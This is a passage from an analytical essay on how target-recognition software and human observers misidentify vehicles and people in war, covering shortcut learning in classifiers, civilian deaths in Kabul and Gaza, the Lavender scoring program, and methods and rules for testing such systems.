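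### Infrared cameras and vision-language models

Similar failures occur with other sensors. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find and label four types of vehicle, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, in US Army infrared video. At the distances it had trained on, 1 to 2.5 kilometres, the network scored 99.6% on a measure that combines finding vehicles with naming them. At 3 kilometres it scored 37.7%, doing best on the tank (62.2%) and worst on the pickup (16.3%), perhaps because the tank is larger and gives off more heat.

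The high score was probably inflated. The Army had filmed each vehicle for a minute at each distance, once by day and once by night, so the test frames came from the same videos as the training frames. At 3 kilometres, both the background and the vehicle's apparent size were different. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the score fell because of smaller targets, different clutter and lost detail, but their test can't separate these causes. However, a vehicle looks only about a sixth smaller at 3 kilometres than at 2.5, so lost detail alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of more than 60 points.

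Vision-language models, which can describe a picture in words, train on enormous numbers of pictures from everywhere, so they may be less exposed to this problem. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on military vehicles without any special training. When GPT-4o, one of the best, first had to describe what was in the picture, it named 68% of the vehicles correctly at 1 kilometre and 69% at 2 kilometres, but only 34% at 3 to 5 kilometres. It hadn't been trained on these videos, so it can't have memorised their backgrounds, and the loss of detail is the more natural explanation for the drop.

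GPT-4o made at least one mistake that looks like a shortcut. It labelled a tank "boat" in a computer-generated picture badly blurred by simulated rain, and gave "the surrounding water" as part of its reason. Boats are usually in water, so this is a sensible cue in most photographs. But this is a single example, and the reasons a model gives are not always what produced its answer.

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, but unfamiliar views are still a problem. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on 500 examples from South African roads. The models had to match a car in a front-camera picture with the same car from behind, among at least three candidates. People got 94% right with the whole front picture and 92.2% when they saw only the car, cut out from that picture, so they hardly needed the background.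 The models were substantially less reliable than people, although they did better when they could reason before answering. Because the test involved matching individual civilian cars, it provides little evidence of how well the same models would name a tank.

### What the labels leave out

All of these tests score software on an object's type or identity, not its allegiance or intent. They also count every mistake equally. Mistaking a T-72 for a T-62 lowers accuracy as much as mistaking a lorry for a T-72, but only the second mistake is likely to get a civilian driver killed.

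A developer could skip classification by type and train a network to output "hostile" directly. The network would need thousands of pictures that someone had judged to be hostile. If those labels came from records of past attacks, training would reward any feature that predicted soldiers had opened fire, even when they had fired by mistake. The network could then score 99% on a test labeled from the same records, but the score would measure only how well it reproduced the soldiers' decisions.

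## Can hostile intent be read from a person's posture, build or behaviour?

An air-defence crew can query an aircraft's transponder for a code, but a person on foot doesn't carry one. Soldiers and drone crews instead go by what they can see, such as someone's build and posture, what they are carrying and who they are with. A network trained to output "hostile" would learn from judgements like these, so their accuracy matters. In three well-documented cases, in Kabul in 2021 and in Gaza in 2023 and 2024, human observers watched civilians and wrongly decided they were enemies.

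### Build, age and sex

A drone crew can use body size mainly to judge whether someone is an adult, and perhaps whether the adult is a man. Figures from Gaza allow a rough estimate of how much that helps to identify militants. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024; archived by the AI Incident Database, 2024) reports that an Israeli army program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians there as suspected militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, around half of them children, which leaves roughly 600,000 adult men, or about 16 for each person marked.

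Suppose all 37,000 really were fighters and adult men. A randomly chosen resident would then have a 1.6% chance of being a fighter, and a randomly chosen adult man about a 6% chance. The likelihood ratio is only about 4, because a quarter of non-fighters are also adult men.

Size is a much better reason to hold fire than to shoot, since a small figure is very probably a child. Size can still mislead, because a small figure may be a teenager recruited by an armed group, and a boy of 16 can be as tall as an adult.

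### Crouching and digging

Someone burying a bomb has to crouch beside the road and dig, but people crouch by roads for other reasons too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, notes that a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or hurt. In farming country, a person might also be clearing a ditch or planting a field.

If 1,000 people crouch or dig beside a district's roads in a day and two of them are planting bombs, a person seen crouching or digging there has a 0.2% chance of being a bomber. The time of day might help. If only ten people dig by the road after midnight and one is planting a bomb, the chance rises to 10%, though some farmers water their fields at night. A force can't work out these probabilities without counting the innocent diggers, and it has little reason to count people it doesn't attack.

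Machines can also learn to rely on posture to detect people. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which American engineers trained a person detector on Marines walking about, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight succeeded because the detector had learned to recognise people walking upright.

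### A laptop bag in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, a US drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine other civilians in Kabul. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) lists seven children among the dead, the youngest two years old.

The crew was looking for a member of ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, who was threatening to attack Kabul's airport. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports intelligence that the attacker would use a Toyota Corolla. Corollas are common on Afghan roads (The Intercept, 2021). Suppose a city has 100,000 cars and a tenth are Corollas. A correct tip that the attacker will use a Corolla makes each one ten times as likely to be the attacker's, but leaves 10,000 cars to choose from.

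Operators followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, suggested that ordinary actions such as picking up a laptop bag had counted against Ahmadi. Overhead footage can't show whether a bag holds a laptop or a bomb. The tip probably made operators suspicious of the car, which in turn made them suspicious of the bag.

Said blamed confirmation bias, mistakes in carrying out the strike and poor communication. He found no violation of the law, and Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". He also defended the operators, who had hours to interpret what he had studied for weeks, though their eight hours were much longer than the minute the Patriot crew had in Kuwait. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence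 of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that the review found signs of a child at the scene in footage from two minutes before the launch.

Said called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing wider conclusions from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* nevertheless argues that his account casts doubt on the drone programme's basic methods. The threat to the airport and the hurry were certainly unusual, but any crew that watches a stranger from above and interprets his errands in the light of a tip can make the same mistaken inference.

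### Seeing guns that aren't there

Psychologists have produced similar errors in the laboratory. Payne (2001), in *Prejudice and Perception*, showed people a photograph of a face, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool. When they had half a second to identify the object, they called a tool a gun more often after a Black face than after a white one.

*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) describes a video game in which men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. Players had to shoot only the armed men. Under time pressure, they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects about equally well whether the man was Black or white (d′ was similar), but they set a lower threshold for shooting Black men.

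Training seems to help with part of this. When Correll and colleagues repeated the test with police officers in *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), the officers were more accurate than members of the public and used the same threshold for shooting Black and white men. They were still quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black.

Holding a weapon may also affect an observer's judgement. In *Action Alters Object Identification* (2012), Witt and Brockmole found that people holding a toy gun reported more guns in pictures than people holding a ball. A larger repeat of the experiment in 2020 confirmed that holding a gun affected speed and accuracy, but didn't find the shift in the threshold for reporting a gun that the first study reported.

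The volunteers judged still pictures, and half the men in the shooting game were armed, a far higher share than on most streets. The results therefore don't show how often a drone operator will mistake a bag for a rifle, but they make it more plausible that an operator who expects a gun will see one that isn't there.

### Standing near the wrong people

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the food charity World Central Kitchen and killed seven aid workers. One was Australian, and Australia appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. He watched the unedited drone video. His report for Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), gives the fullest official account of how the Israeli brigade decided to strike.

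When a locally hired guard on top of an aid lorry fired into the air, the brigade's fire support commander, who guided the strikes, thought this was consistent with a Hamas hijacking. At the warehouse, two to four gunmen moved among 15 to 20 people around the charity's cars for about ten minutes, and the brigade's officers classified the gunmen as Hamas from the video alone. A drone operator then thought he saw one of the charity's drivers put a gun into a car. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Israeli officials later said it was probably only a bag.

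The gunmen drove north in their own vehicle while the aid workers drove west. A drone followed the gunmen for about three minutes, until they went into another warehouse and the brigade stopped pursuing them. The brigade then attacked the aid workers.

Even if all the gunmen belonged to Hamas, they were only between a tenth and a quarter of the people standing around the cars. The Irish Examiner's *‘Guilt by association’*, a reprint of a Guardian investigation from September 2026, explains that the rest came under suspicion through "incrimination", a practice that lets Israeli commanders in the field designate people as terrorists, including by association. Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who ordered the strikes, said the aid workers had "mixed together" with militants, by which he meant being near them, talking to them or "hanging out", all of which drivers, loaders and guards at a warehouse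 do every day.

The survivors also remained under suspicion as they moved from one car to the next. Two people escaped from the first car into the second, and after the second strike two survivors reached the third, where they died. Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general, told the Guardian that anyone who leaves an "incriminated" vehicle and enters another makes the second one a target as well. But anyone would run to the nearest car after a missile hit theirs. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) concluded that the second and third strikes broke its rules, because nobody had identified the targets afresh. A senior officer from the first military investigation agreed, saying of the later strikes that "you don't know whom you're striking".

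It is disputed how far the error was Mendel's own. The army dismissed him, but an anonymous fellow officer guessed that 99% of qualified officers would have ordered the first strike in his place and 80% the third. If this one man's guesses are roughly right, the rule caused most of the harm and the army would gain little by replacing Mendel. *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings* (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026) reports that military prosecutors decided in August 2026 not to open a criminal investigation.

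The two accounts also differ about the guards. Binskin couldn't rule out that their employer had links to Hamas, while the Guardian says the assumption proved groundless. Even if the employer had such links, that would not have made the people in the charity's cars fighters.

### Driving fast, or the wrong way

The prosecutors did order criminal investigations into two other cases, and Ben Kimon and Crissy describe what the troops had noticed in each. In March 2025, soldiers waiting in ambush in Rafah heard that five vehicles were approaching at high speed. The vehicles stopped close by, the people inside got out quickly, and the soldiers opened fire. Those vehicles and another that the soldiers had shot at an hour earlier were ambulances and a fire engine. A UN vehicle arrived about 15 minutes later, and the troops fired on that too. Fifteen people died in all. The army says six of them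 were affiliated with Hamas.

Arriving fast and jumping out of a vehicle is not enough to show hostile intent, because ambulance crews do this too, as attackers may well do. Near a place where soldiers have just shot at a vehicle, ambulances may be the most likely vehicles to approach at speed.

The other case began in January 2024, when troops in Gaza City fired at a family's car that was driving towards them, against the evacuation direction the army had announced. They killed five of the people inside. Two girls initially survived, including six-year-old Hind Rajab, but both later died, as did two paramedics sent to help them. A car going the wrong way might be carrying fighters, or a family that has missed the order, found the road blocked or gone back for a relative. The direction of travel reflects how well people have received and can follow an instruction, which in a bombarded city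 may have little to do with which side they are on.

### A white flag in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas walked towards Israeli troops in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City. They had taken off their shirts, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. According to The Times of Israel's *Initial IDF probe* (2023), a soldier several dozen metres away thought Hamas was luring his unit into a trap. He opened fire, shouting "terrorists!", and killed two of the hostages.

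The third, who had fled into a building, shouted "help" in Hebrew about 15 minutes later. The battalion commander ordered his men to hold their fire and called to him to come out. Two soldiers who hadn't heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead as he came towards them.

Hostages and rescuers had missed each other for days, as the IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023) describes:

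- On 10 December troops found a note in Hebrew reading "Help" at the mouth of a tunnel. They took it for a lure.
- The same day, soldiers fighting at a building heard voices inside crying "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They suspected a trick, left the building and directed tank and helicopter fire at it.
- On 14 December a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the men would die. Barrels of a kind common in booby-trapped areas stood nearby, so the army suspected a trap.

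The soldiers had reason to be suspicious, since Hamas had used tricks to draw troops into rigged buildings before. If an enemy can imitate a cry for help perfectly, the cry has a likelihood ratio of 1, and soldiers can rely only on what they already expected. These soldiers' expectations were badly wrong. The investigators found that troops weren't sufficiently aware that hostages might walk up to them.

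Some of the evidence was harder to fake than a shout. A man without a shirt can't be hiding an explosive vest under it, although he could still be bait for an ambush. The signs had also referred to three hostages, and three men appeared the next day. Together, these signals pointed to hostages much more strongly than any one of them did, but soldiers explained each away as it came. People who already suspect a trap can dismiss almost any evidence, because they can take more convincing signs of a hostage as proof of a more elaborate deception.

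Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, found no malice but said the shooting should not have happened. The men weren't moving in a threatening way and were holding a white flag, so the soldiers should have confirmed the men's identities before firing. This seems right, although the first soldier had a poor view of the spot where the flag was.

### A score for everyone in Gaza

An army can use phone records and travel patterns to judge people it has never seen. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, the program that produced the figure of 37,000. They said Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

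Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the program uses positive-unlabelled learning, based on a 2023 lecture by an Israeli intelligence officer about what is probably the same tool. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both classes, but the army has only a list of known militants and a much larger population whose status it doesn't know for certain. The program therefore learns which features make someone resemble the people on the list.

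Elkan and Noto (2008) worked out in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* when this resemblance can stand in for a probability. If the list is a random sample of all members, then

P(on the list | features) = c × P(member | features)

where c is the share of members who are on the list. The program can estimate the left-hand side from its data. To get the chance of membership, someone has to divide by c, and nobody knows how many members have escaped notice.

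Suppose 500 people share a certain pattern of phone use and 20 of them are on a list of known militants. If the list is a fair sample containing a tenth of all militants, about 200 of the 500 are militants, or 40%. But the program would receive identical data if intelligence officers had found many of the listed militants because of that pattern, so that half the militants who show it were already listed. In that case, only 40 of the 500 would be militants, or 8%.

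In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with two researchers who have studied Lavender, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock describes the system's score as a probability, while the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes it as a statistical similarity converted to a scale. Rehak's description is safer, because a list of known militants probably overrepresents those who are easier to find through surveillance.

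Outsiders don't know which features Lavender uses. Human Rights Watch points to a 2021 book in which Yossi Sariel, then head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. His examples of features include belonging to a chat group with a known militant and often changing one's phone or address. But a chat group may consist of cousins or neighbours, and people also change phones because they break them, sell them or pass them on to their children.

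War makes behavioural cues less reliable as signs of hostile intent. In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people, over 40% of Gaza's population, to leave the north of the territory. A change of address may have been a useful cue when few people moved, but it loses its value once the army has ordered everyone in an area to leave. A program that still gives it the same weight will flag displaced civilians as suspects.

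### What the Israeli military says

The IDF denied all this in a reply to the Guardian, saying it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described what the newspaper had asked about as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful.

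This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the officer said his unit ranked people by likeness to known militants and chose a threshold. Abraham obtained the slides. So a scoring tool of this kind very probably existed. How the army used it in the war is much less certain, because the evidence comes from anonymous officers, and Human Rights Watch couldn't establish when or where the army used such tools. The lecturer, like the IDF, stressed that people made the final decisions.

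### What a 10% error rate means

According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the program for general use.

This figure is more useful than most claims of accuracy because it covers only the people the program marked, so it already accounts for the base rate. If it holds for all 37,000, the program made about 3,700 mistakes. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

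The figure applies only to the threshold in use on the day of the check. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days when his unit ran out of targets, superiors shouted for more, and under that pressure the unit attacked "at a lower threshold". If the score was at all informative, the error rate must have been higher among the people added on those days.

The label "Hamas operative" is a bigger problem. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, police and civil defence. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Another source asked whether the term covers people who help Hamas without a salary, or people who have left the group.

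If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. Suppose they approved 270 people out of 300, and a fifth of those 270 were civil servants. Only 216 would then belong to the military wing, and the error rate would be 28% rather than 10%. On a list of 37,000, over 10,000 people would be misidentified. There is no evidence that the share was a fifth, but the reported 10% doesn't rule it out, because it measures how often the checkers agreed with the program, and they may have made the same mistake.

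A strike can hit the wrong person even when the intended target was labelled correctly. Officers located people through their phones, and B. said a common error was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or "just a random man". Human Rights Watch considers phone location too imprecise for such attacks. These errors come on top of the 10%. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

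A score for membership in an armed group also can't be used to judge intent, because a man gets the same score when he is asleep at home as when he is on his way to attack.

### Judgement or patience

Ramos has reason to distrust his own judgement, because in August 2009 he gave his men permission to fire and they wounded two fellow Rangers. They were twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan, and radio intercepts, reports from his snipers and confirmation from his machine-gun team had all indicated that the targets were enemy fighters.

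Ramos still concludes that a person must make the decision. He thinks software could have helped him by pointing out contradictions, but that judging intent in close combat requires understanding context and social cues, which computers inherently cannot do. "AI computes; it does not judge", he writes, and he doesn't expect more data or computing power to change that. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace.

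The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a narrower case in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). To recognise surrender, a soldier has to recognise what another person intends, often from improvised signals. Sparrow accepts weapons that can't recognise surrender if they hit their target soon after launch, when there is little time to surrender. He objects to such weapons when they search for targets for long periods.

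In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even at the risk of being destroyed. He adds that fear and anger don't distort a robot's perception, and he cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of how stress can distort human judgment.

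The shooting in Shejaiya partly supports Arkin. The first soldier feared a trap, and a machine could have let the men come closer at no risk to itself, though any soldiers beside it would still have been in danger. The case is awkward for Ramos because the soldiers did use context. They knew about Hamas's tricks, so they saw a white flag as a threat. A crude rule never to shoot at anyone showing a white flag would have done better that day, although an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it. But human understanding also nearly saved the third man. The battalion commander heard Hebrew, realised what it might mean and changed his mind within moments.

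Arkin's argument fits the Kabul and aid convoy attacks less well, because the people who chose to fire were watching through drones and already had no need to protect themselves. Being safe lets a commander hold fire for longer, but only if the commander is willing to. The Kabul crew feared for others at the airport, and a robot's designers would also have to consider danger to others. Israeli officers told the Guardian that the convoy posed no imminent threat to anyone, but the brigade attacked it anyway.

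Lavender is a harder test because it could not act out of self-preservation or anger. B. praised it for this, saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He added that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." By his account, the pressure for more targets came from people, who responded by lowering the program's threshold.

Ramos's claim that machines can never judge is stronger than his argument needs. A targeted person's safety depends on how often the shooter is wrong, and a program that made fewer mistakes than soldiers on the same scenes would save lives whether or not it understood those scenes. But nobody has yet shown that a program can do this in a street full of civilians. The networks that learned to recognise the grass around tanks instead of the tanks are a reason to require evidence from the street where the program will operate. Ramos's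 exception for simple settings is also doubtful, because Patriot's mistakes happened in exactly the kind of structured airspace he has in mind.

A perfect weapon detector would have helped in only some of these cases. It would have recognised the driver's bag outside the warehouse as a bag, which might have prevented the first strike, but it would still have detected the guards' guns. In Kabul it could only have confirmed that Ahmadi was carrying a laptop bag, and the crew still would not have known what was in it.

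The best evidence about the convoy came from the charity rather than the drone video. The charity had given the Israeli military details of its route and vehicles, along with photographs of its staff, but this information never reached the brigade. The brigade asked the army's liaison office about the armed men, and the office tried to reach the charity through its headquarters in the United States. DFAT found that this exchange of messages was apparently still under way after the missiles had hit.

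## How can reliance on the wrong feature be found before use?

An ordinary test can't reveal a shortcut that works as well in the test pictures as in the training pictures. To find one, developers have to test the system on pictures in which only the vehicle predicts the label, and measure how far the score falls.

### Hiding the vehicle or the ground

Testers can check whether a network relies on the background by blanking out the vehicle in every picture, training the network on what is left and seeing whether it still beats guessing. If it does, the background contains clues to the vehicle's type, as Shaya found with radar pictures. A blank patch cut to fit each vehicle would also show whether it was a bus or a car, so Shaya used a square of the same size for all of them. Shaya also set each picture's contrast from the visible pixels alone, because a bright vehicle could otherwise have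 changed how the ground around it looked.

This test shows that a shortcut is available, but the network an army plans to use may not rely on it. To find out, testers can blank out parts of the pictures they give the finished network, as Belloni and colleagues did, though the unfamiliar patches may lower its score. They can also calculate which pixels most affected each answer. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, who did this for a network that named 97.6% of MSTAR vehicles correctly and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten types. They also got 97.2% using the vehicles alone, so a network may rely on the ground even though it hardly needs it to do well on MSTAR.

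None of these methods will find a shortcut on the vehicle itself. If every T-72 in a collection carries fuel drums on the back, a network may learn to recognise the drums rather than the tank, and it will still score well when the ground is hidden.

### Swapping the ground

Testers can also paste each vehicle onto ground from another picture. In the earlier example of tanks on sand and lorries on grass, a program that relies only on the ground would get every picture wrong if testers put every tank on grass and every lorry on sand. If they chose the new ground at random, it would do no better than guessing. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found that accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the ground in the test pictures.

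Pasting the vehicle onto new ground gives the network a complete picture, but the picture may have a visible seam. In radar pictures, part of a vehicle's echo has also bounced off the ground beside it, so some of the old background is copied with the vehicle. If the new ground comes from the same collection, the test can't show what will happen on ground that the collection lacks.

### Holding out whole places and angles

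A more realistic test keeps whole places out of the training pictures, as ATRNet-STAR's test on new scenes does. Testers can tell from a low score that a network fails, but they still need to hide the background to find out why. A network that works at a new factory may also fail in a wood. Developers can leave out each place in turn, but all the places in a collection may share the same radar and individual vehicles. The same limits apply to viewing angles. ATRNet-STAR's angles are 15° apart, so testers can't use it to measure how much a 5° change would reduce accuracy.

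Developers can find some shortcuts before training a network by checking which types of vehicle appear in which places. In ATRNet-STAR's standard test on new scenes, the training pictures show 40 types of vehicle on sandstone but only 11 on bare soil. A network can therefore rule out 29 types from bare soil alone, which helps it in training but may mislead it elsewhere.

### Reporting the worst group

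Suppose the tank and lorry program is tested on 1,000 pictures. The table compares a version that relies only on the ground with one that relies only on the vehicle's outline.

| Pictures | Number | Right, using the ground | Right, using the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks on sand | 475 | 100% | 85% |
| Tanks on grass | 25 | 0% | 85% |
| Lorries on grass | 475 | 100% | 85% |
| Lorries on sand | 25 | 0% | 85% |
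| All | 1,000 | 95% | 85% |

The version that never recognises a tank on grass has the better average. If developers also had to publish the score for the worst group, a buyer would see the problem. Averages from real tests also hide differences. The accuracy that Shaya found for vehicles missing from the library at 60° averaged 9%, but individual runs ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%, depending mostly on which vehicles were missing.

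The worst group is often small, which makes its score unreliable. If a network gets 21 of 25 tanks on grass right, its true accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Testers also have to think of the groups beforehand, and nobody can list every condition that might matter. A tester who never recorded the type of ground, for example, can't calculate the score for tanks on grass.

### Why a program can be sure and wrong

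A program is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Testers check this by grouping answers by confidence and counting how many in each group are correct. But a program calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another, as with the tank and lorry program that combined both cues.

Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. Most classifiers give each class a raw score and convert the scores to percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a program that knows only tanks and lorries gives a picture 6 for tank and 1 for lorry. Its confidence that the picture shows a tank is

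e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e¹) = 99.3%

A bus might score −1 for tank and −6 for lorry because it doesn't look much like either. The formula again gives 99.3% for tank, since the result depends only on the gap between the scores. The percentages have to add up to 100, so a program without a "none of these" option divides the full 100% among the classes it was trained on.

Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing every score by a number chosen using test pictures. Dividing by 2 lowers the 99.3% to 92% for both the tank and the bus, so rejecting only the bus requires other information, such as how high the raw scores are or how far the picture lies from anything in the training set. Developers can also add a "none of these" class and train it on other objects. They should test either method on objects left out of training, but they can test only the ones they think of, and a new vehicle that closely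 resembles a known one may still be mistaken for it.

### Letting the program decline

A program can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its confidence is low. To measure how much this reduces errors, testers rank the test pictures by confidence and plot the error rate against the share of pictures the program decides.

Suppose a program labels 1,000 pictures. Its 500 most confident answers include 5 errors, the next 300 include 15 and the last 200 include 80. If the program decides only the first 500, its error rate is 1%. If it decides the first 800, the rate is 2.5%, and if it decides all 1,000, the rate is 10%. A user who can accept a 2.5% error rate has to find people to judge the other 200. If the error rate were 10% however many pictures the program decided, its confidence would be useless for choosing which ones to pass on to people.

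The curve applies only to conditions like those of the test. With a threshold of 90% confidence, the tank and lorry program decides 82% of the pictures from its original location but only 50% from the new one, where it is wrong far more often. Its users there would not know the error rate, but they could see that it was declining half of the pictures instead of about a fifth. This warning is useful but not dependable, because a program can also stay confident when conditions change.

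Shaya suggests a rule that doesn't use the network's confidence. The user always knows the radar's angle, so the program could compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and defer to an analyst when the gap is large. The rule is sensible and needs little computation, but it depends on which vehicles count as candidates. At 60°, Shaya's networks usually misidentified a vehicle missing from the library at that angle as one that the library covered there. If the program checks only the vehicle the network names, it will find no gap in those cases and will defer only the others, most of which the network got right. If it checks all 40 vehicles, it will defer every picture taken at 60°. For the rule to work, someone has to decide which vehicles could plausibly be in the area.

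### How many trials are enough

A test with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without an error, or about 47,000 if one error occurs.

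Even a good system may fail such a test. To have a 95% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error, it needs a true error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Yet an error rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't especially safe for a system like Patriot, whose batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. At that rate, every million observations would produce about 100 mistakes.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer tests a program on 30,000 video frames, 1,000 from each of 30 scenes. If the program is always either right or wrong throughout a scene, the developer has really run 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. Usually the frames in a scene are only partly alike. Statisticians then estimate the number of independent trials as

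N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of frames, m is the number per scene and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same scene. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 frames are worth about 300, and the upper bound is 1%.

Published image counts can therefore mislead. Shaya points out that ATRNet-STAR's advertised total of 194,324 images counts each one twice, in two coordinate systems. The public release has 97,375 distinct images, from just five scenes. If a network worked well in all five, and they were a random sample of the places where an army might fight, it could still fail in up to 45% of such places. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

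### What better training has achieved

Training on the vehicle alone helps under changed conditions, but not nearly enough. Shaya's results for each scene were:

| Where the test pictures came from | Trained on whole pictures | Trained on vehicles alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes used in training | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| Factory | 23.9% | 32.5% |
| City | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Woodland | 20.0% | 23.9% |

The networks trained on vehicles alone did better in every new scene and lost only two points in the familiar ones, but they still got about seven in ten new pictures wrong. Their results also depended on the dataset marking where each vehicle is. In use, other software would have to find the vehicle first and could make mistakes.

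Varying the background in training is another remedy. Li and colleagues made networks rely less on the ground by randomising its brightness. But they measured this on MSTAR's own test set, so their results don't show whether the networks would do better in a new place.

Li and colleagues also found that starting from a network trained on ordinary photographs raised one model's test score from 55% to 98% and made it rely less on the ground. That model still relied on the ground more than any of the others they tested.

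A more direct approach is to change what training rewards. Ordinary training reduces the average error, so the tank and lorry program does better by following the ground. If developers instead train it to reduce the error in the group where it is highest, following the ground becomes a bad choice, because it identifies 0% of tanks on grass correctly, while following the outline is 85% accurate in every group. Average accuracy at home falls from 95% to 85%, which a developer may find hard to explain to a buyer who looks only at averages. The method also needs a record of the ground in each training picture, and a large network may memorise the few tanks on grass instead of learning the outline.

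Neither Shaya nor Li and colleagues tested this method. Shaya lists several other methods, such as dimming the background in steps or penalising a network for attending to anything outside the vehicle, but leaves it to later work to find out which works best when the scene changes.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires "realistic" testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them, including tests against enemies who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a system that uses AI. After the first round of operational tests, developers must test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. The armed services must also watch for changes in the environment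 that call for more testing.

These are sensible requirements, and the last one directly addresses the problem of new places. But the directive doesn't specify an error rate, a number of trials or any of the tests for shortcuts. Its goal for developers is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A senior official is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. A developer could satisfy the directive's wording with 30,000 frames from 30 scenes, unless an experienced tester objected.

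Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some of them, including weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. This seems to describe Patriot's automatic mode. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Weapons that are exempt or receive a waiver must still be tested.

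In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from caution to speed. In late July Tan described the update as pending, and no new version appears to have been published since.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new version should explicitly cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that hit those targets. This would probably help, because the same mistaken label can cause an attack wherever the software runs.

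### The office that checks the tests

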